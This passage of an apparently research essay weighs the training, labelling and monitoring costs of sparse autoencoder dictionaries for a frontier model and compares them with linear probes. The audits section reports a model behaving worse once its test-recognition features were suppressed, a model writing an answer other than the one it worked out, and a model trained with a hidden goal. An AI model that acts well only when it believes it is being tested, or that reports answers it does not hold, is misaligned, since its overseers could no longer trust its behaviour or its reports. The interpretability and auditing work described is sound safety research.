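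Sharing work with a newly pretrained model is harder because training from a new random start gives its coordinates different meanings, even if it has the same width as its predecessor, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro does. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* by learning two linear maps, one from the small model's activations to the large model's and one back. Placing the small model's SAE between the maps gives an SAE for the large model, and because the maps are linear, they can be multiplied into the SAE's weights.

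An SAE moved from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B performed poorly without further training, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained. All its atoms lie in a subspace with only as many dimensions as the smaller model, so it cannot represent anything outside that subspace. Transfer between models of equal width would not have this limitation.

The transferred SAE did much better as a warm start. When transferred from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% fewer FLOPs than training from scratch, counting the compute for the maps. For small dictionaries, the maps took more compute than they saved. That should not matter for a frontier model, where a map has far fewer weights than a wide dictionary. The more serious limitation is that Chen and colleagues used pairs of models from the same family, trained on the same data. Successive frontier models are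 also trained on different data, and the newer one has concepts the older one lacks.

A team could also train one set of atoms for several models together. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) did this for three vision and text encoders. It added up each atom's scores across the encoders and activated the same top atoms in all of them, much as Tropp and colleagues did for related signals. With 8,192 atoms, 84% were active for all three encoders and the rest were dead for all three. In an earlier method without this rule, only 45% were active for all three. Training shared atoms takes as much compute as training separate dictionaries, but researchers have to interpret each atom only once.

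### What a laboratory could save in a year

Suppose a laboratory pretrains one model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro each year and releases three updates to it, one every three months. Each release gets a 16-million-atom suite, trained with sparse kernels. Suppose also that a warm start from last year's model saves 40%, the middle of Chen and colleagues' range, and that grouping layers halves the compute. The main unknown is how many tokens it takes to fine-tune a suite after an update, so the next table covers both 10% and 50% of the original number.

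| Plan | New model | Three updates | Total, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train every suite from scratch | 6% | 18% | 24% |
| Fine-tune for updates with a tenth of the tokens | 6% | 1.8% | 7.8% |
| Also start from last year's suite | 3.6% | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| The same, but updates need half the tokens | 3.6% | 9% | 12.6% |
| A tenth of the tokens, with grouped layers | 1.8% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

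Fine-tuning alone would save about two-thirds of the compute, and all the forms of reuse together would save nearly 90% if their savings combine fully. They may not, because grouping and warm starts both avoid relearning common features. The three updates contribute more to the savings than the new model does, because there are more of them and each saves more. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rental prices, the yearly bill would fall from about $4.4 million to between $0.5 million and $2.3 million.

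Fine-tuning with a tenth of the tokens works least well for rare new concepts. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears only 400 times in 4 billion tokens, a tenth of 40 billion. New concepts also need free atoms. If 7% of the atoms are dead, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary, about 1.2 million are available at each layer once the laboratory revives them. The laboratory could make the dictionaries more likely to learn new concepts by choosing fine-tuning text that resembles whatever the update added, such as a new programming language or a new kind of safety training. It could also train a few layers from scratch as a check on the rest.

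## What it costs to use the dictionaries, and whether they repay it

Training produces a list of unlabeled directions, and before researchers can use one, they have to work out what it responds to. A company that wants to monitor a deployed model also has to run the encoder on the model's live traffic. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, either task can cost more than training the dictionaries.

### Labelling the atoms

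A suite with just over a million atoms at each of 61 layers has 64 million atoms, far too many for people to examine. The usual method finds passages in which an atom is active, marks the active tokens, and asks a language model what the passages have in common. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 40 passages of 32 tokens per atom and estimated a cost of $200 per million atoms. That estimate looks too low, because their own cost figures imply about $0.35 per million tokens, which would put the passages alone at about $440 per million atoms. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) used less text per atom and measured prompts of about 1,000 tokens and answers of about 30.

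The next table assumes 2,000 input tokens and 50 output tokens per label. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists the small model GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, and the much stronger GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. GPT-6.2 Sol, which is between them, cost $2 and $10 in November 2026, according to *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). The table uses a test that Paulo and colleagues call fuzzing, in which a language model reads 100 passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the label fits the marked tokens. This takes about 19,600 input tokens per atom.

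| | 1 million atoms per layer | 16 million atoms per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms in all 61 layers | 64 million | 1.02 billion |
| Labels from GPT-6 Luna | $14,000 | $230,000 |
| Labels from GPT-6.2 Sol | $290,000 | $4.6 million |
| Labels from GPT-6 Astra | $1.4 million | $23 million |
| One test of every label, GPT-6 Luna | $130,000 | $2.1 million |
| One test of every label, GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.7 million | $43 million |
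| Training the dictionaries with sparse kernels | $31,000 | $1.1 million |

With the cheapest model, labelling costs less than training, but testing the labels costs about nine times as much as writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending in the same ratio, with $5 for labelling 540 atoms and $45 for scoring the labels. Much of each test prompt is the same for every atom, so the discount for repeated text would reduce the cost of testing by about 60%. A team that only wants to know the average quality of its labels could test 1% of them, for $1,300 or $21,000 with Luna.

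The cheapest labels may not be good enough for a wide dictionary. *FADE* (2025) found that stronger models write better descriptions, and that a slightly wrong description is more likely to fail in a larger dictionary, where each atom responds to something narrower. Paulo and colleagues found little difference between Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although they had not tuned their prompts for Claude. Reasoning also adds to the cost. *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (Willison, 2026) notes that Anthropic's small model matches Luna's price for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, but users cannot turn its reasoning off. A thousand tokens of reasoning per atom would more than triple the cost of a label.

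*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a more careful method, in which an agent proposes a label, writes test sentences, checks whether they activate the atom, and revises the label. The method uses 13 language model calls and about 17,000 tokens per atom. At the reported $0.006 per atom with a small model, labeling would cost about $380,000 for the million-atom suite and $6.1 million for the larger one.

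Labeling rare atoms requires a large text sample. When Paulo and colleagues ran a dictionary of 131,000 atoms for Gemma 2 9B on 10 million tokens, 15% never became active. Finding 40 passages for a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens takes about 400 million tokens. Encoding those tokens at every layer with the 16-million-atom suite would cost about $11,000, so collecting the passages is a small part of the total cost.

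Most atoms may never need a label. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a way to label single atoms on demand that runs 87.4% fewer tokens through the model and the dictionary than a full scan does. For large numbers of atoms, a full scan needs fewer tokens, because one scan can serve all of them. Methods that describe an atom by its effect on the model's output take 100 to 1,000 times less compute than the usual search for activating passages, according to *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). At $0.0045 per label, a laboratory that examines 10,000 atoms in a year would pay $45 for labels from GPT-6.2 Sol. But researchers can search a dictionary by topic only if its atoms are already labelled.

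### Running the dictionaries on live traffic

A monitor can find which atoms are active by running only the encoder, which takes 2dm FLOPs per token at each layer. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 98 billion FLOPs per token. The costs below assume the same rental price and GPU utilization as the training estimates.

| Dictionaries in use | Extra compute, relative to the model | Cost per million tokens |
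|---|---|---|
| 16,384 atoms, all 61 layers | 15% | $0.03 |
| 1 million atoms, one layer | 15% | $0.03 |
| 1 million atoms, all layers | 9.4 times | $1.80 |
| 16 million atoms, one layer | 2.5 times | $0.46 |
| 16 million atoms, all layers | 150 times | $28 |

Running the million-atom suite on every token would cost almost as much per million tokens as OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Sol input. Training without sparse kernels takes six matrix products per token and encoding takes one, so monitoring will have used more compute than training once the monitor has processed six times as many tokens as the dictionaries were trained on. For the million-atom suite that is 96 billion tokens, which a service handling a million tokens per second would process in 27 hours. The encoders would also occupy about 12 H100s for each copy of the million-atom suite and more than 180 for each copy of the 16-million-atom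 suite.

A company could instead run the suite on a sample of its traffic, or only on conversations flagged by a filter that uses less compute. With a JumpReLU dictionary, it could also compute only the atoms it wants to watch, because each atom has its own threshold. A TopK dictionary has to score every atom first. Watching 1,000 JumpReLU atoms takes about 14 million FLOPs per token, or 0.015% of the model's own compute. Each atom then works like a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates with a threshold. But researchers train a probe on labelled examples of one concept, which makes probes the obvious baseline for dictionaries.

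### How much of the model a dictionary captures

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with reconstructions from their 16-million-atom dictionary, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on an older measure, in which setting the activations to zero scores 0% and leaving them unchanged scores 100%. Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with compute because setting the residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction gets a high score on the older measure.

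Later projects have mostly published reconstruction error or the rise in prediction loss, so progress since 2024 is hard to judge. A rise in loss can be roughly converted to compute using the scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, in which a language model's loss falls as training compute to the power of 0.05. The roughly 6% rise that Ghilardi and colleagues measured with their grouped dictionaries would be equivalent to cutting training compute to about a third of the original. But their models had at most a billion parameters, and larger models are harder to reconstruct. No comparable figure for a recent frontier model seems to be public.

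A dictionary that loses this much cannot replace the model in a safety argument that depends on examining everything in the model. It may still help find particular concepts, and several groups have tested this directly.

### Tests against cheaper methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or telling whether an athlete plays basketball. They trained classifiers on the most relevant atoms of Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and compared them with five standard methods that used the raw activations. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, first with the dictionary classifiers included and then without them, and compared the two selections on new data. With plenty of training examples, a dictionary classifier was selected for 14 of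 the 113 tasks, and including the dictionary classifiers slightly lowered average performance.

They expected dictionaries to do better in harder conditions, because classifiers built on atoms that match real concepts should be more robust. But adding dictionary classifiers gave no improvement on average when there were few examples or when one class was rare. An ordinary linear probe did better than the dictionary classifiers when labels were wrong or when test prompts differed from the training prompts. Dictionary width made relatively little difference between 16,000 and 1 million atoms. Vafaii and colleagues' standard SAEs likewise gained almost nothing from being 32 times as wide. This is direct evidence against using wider dictionaries, at least for concepts common enough to appear in such tests.

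In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to safety work, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers, then tested them on datasets and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training data. A linear probe was nearly perfect even on the new data. A classifier using a single atom could not fit the training set. One using about 20 atoms could, but it did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new data. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

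Linear probes also did worse when Smith and colleagues trained them on the dictionary's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the dictionary had discarded information that the task needed. A wider dictionary might keep more of it, which makes this result weaker evidence against scaling than the first. But a linear probe is already close to perfect on this task and costs almost nothing. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 1,024 examples of 1,024 tokens would cost less than a dollar, and the probe has only 7,168 weights and an offset.

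Dictionaries have also been tested for steering, which means forcing an atom to be active while the model writes in order to change what it writes. In 2025, the AxBench benchmark showed that dictionaries steered worse than simple baselines, and that prompting worked much better than either. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that bad labels caused much of the failure. They matched atoms to the tags that Stack Exchange users had put on their posts, kept the 50 best matches for each forum, and chose a steering strength for each atom. For several forums, steering then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, but was still worse than prompting. The result shows that some atoms are better than their automatic labels suggest, but it required human tags and covers only a tiny, selected part of a dictionary with 131,000 atoms.

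Atoms that are easy to describe are not necessarily useful for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked the SAEs twice, by how well a language model could describe their atoms and by how well the atoms steered. The rank correlation was 0.30, meaning the two rankings agreed on about 65% of pairs of SAEs. When Wang and colleagues selected the atoms that most changed the model's confidence in its next token, steering improved by 52.5% on average and the correlation fell to about zero. A laboratory therefore cannot use easily described atoms as evidence that a dictionary will help it control a model.

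### Where dictionaries have helped

A dictionary can reveal a concept that nobody had thought of, whereas probes and prompts require a researcher to know what to look for. Most of the successes of dictionaries have come from revealing such concepts. Smith and colleagues used their SAEs to find that the harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets, and corrected this before running the main comparison. They note that the correction may have helped the linear probes, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar dataset flaws using simple methods that needed no dictionary.

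Anthropic has used dictionaries in audits of models it released. In the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, researchers looked for atoms whose activity on prompts designed to test for misbehavior had increased over training. Some of these atoms represented fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned less often that it might be in a test and sometimes behaved worse, so part of its good behavior had depended on recognizing tests. In the 2026 audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used dictionaries to study episodes in which the model worked out one answer but kept writing another. Atoms associated with panic and anxiety were active during some of these episodes.

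Such audits rarely include a comparison with cheaper tools. In an exercise that Anthropic published in 2025, four teams tried to discover the hidden goal that a model had been trained to pursue. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only chat with it failed. SAEs helped, but searching the training data by meaning, which needs no dictionary, also worked well.

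Circuits are harder to trace without a dictionary. In 2025 Anthropic researchers applied cross-layer transcoders to Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how the model completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Atoms for Texas became active in an intermediate step before the answer, Austin, and replacing them with atoms for another state changed the answer to that state's capital. The transcoder had about 30 million atoms across all layers, fewer than half the total in the million-atom suite for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

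More atoms can be a disadvantage in circuit tracing, because each active atom is another node to trace. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with 262,000 atoms for finding concepts, but suggests that people who trace circuits may prefer 16,000, since the computation can become very large on bigger models.

### Different seeds, different atoms

An SAE's atoms depend partly on its seed, the number that sets its random starting weights. When Paulo and Belrose changed the seed for dictionaries of 131,000 atoms on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the atoms recurred. ConSDL was designed to make the atoms more consistent across runs, but Choi and colleagues tested it only on small models.

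Nelson and colleagues prove that a stable dictionary would not be enough, because two encoders can use the same atoms differently. Both can reconstruct a signal perfectly, as with the different codes for (3, 1) in the toy dictionary, but a researcher would draw different conclusions from each about which concepts were active.

The codes are nearly unique when the atoms don't overlap too much. Specifically, for the combinations of atoms that occur in the data, the squared length of the reconstruction has to be close to the sum of the squared weights. The sum a₂ + a₃ fails this test because its squared length is 3.6 and its squared weights add up to 2. Classical theory requires the condition to hold for every combination of k atoms, which nobody can check in a wide dictionary. Nelson and colleagues require it only for combinations the encoder produces, and for pairs of these combined, so a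 team can measure it on its own dictionary.

Disagreement between seeds makes each useful atom more expensive. If only 30% of the atoms in the 16-million-atom suite recurred, the laboratory would get about 300 million recurring atoms instead of a billion, and each would cost more than three times as much. The laboratory would also have to relabel most of the suite after retraining from scratch.

Two runs could learn different atoms that are all real if the model has far more features than the dictionary has atoms, because each run may find a different part of the same true set of features. In that case, the share of atoms that recur across runs should rise as dictionaries get wider. Choi and colleagues' results lean the other way, but mainly for small vision models, so they do not rule out this explanation for a frontier language model. A laboratory could test it by training two dictionaries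 at each of two or three widths for one layer before paying to train them for all 61 layers.

### The dispute over priorities

After their tests in 2025, Smith and colleagues gave less priority to basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. They were convinced by the difficulty of finding tasks on which dictionaries beat simple baselines, rather than by any single result. If dictionaries were a large step forward, they reasoned, such tasks should be easier to find. They still expected dictionaries to help with unexplained behavior, and asked whether much cheaper training could produce dictionaries of acceptable quality. Google DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 that December. The two decisions are compatible, because a team can stop trying to improve a tool and still supply it to others.

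The argument for more coverage is that the negative results arose because current dictionaries leave out features, a gap that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in 2024. Two findings support this explanation. Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary lacked features for some London boroughs, and DeepMind's dictionaries discarded information about harmful requests.

More atoms will not help if the method itself loses the features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen even when a dictionary has an atom for every feature. Suppose a model represents two features in opposite directions, and both are active, with strengths of 1 and 0.8. They mostly cancel in the activation, so the SAE reports one feature at 0.2 and misses the other. The paper proves that SAEs recover the true features when these are so sparse that two are almost never active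 together. Real activations probably combine many features, although most of them need not point in opposite directions.

Models trained to answer questions about activations in ordinary language are beginning to compete with dictionaries for open-ended questions. In late 2025, Karvonen and colleagues trained such models, which they call activation oracles. On four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat earlier methods that also look inside the model. A laboratory could fine-tune one describing model for many layers instead of training a dictionary for each. But the describing model can produce a plausible answer that is wrong, and it gives researchers no list of active atoms to check. The two approaches can also be combined. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a language model to put an atom's direction into words, which could reduce the cost of labelling.

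The tests so far mostly use concepts that researchers already had in mind, which favors probes. Wider coverage would be most valuable for finding rare behaviors that nobody expected. A fair test would give several teams of auditors the same model, along with a narrow dictionary, a wide one, a describing model or only ordinary search tools, and count how many planted problems each team found. The million-atom suite costs $46,000 to train and label, which is cheap enough for such a test. The result would be better evidence on whether to build a larger suite than another measurement of reconstruction error.
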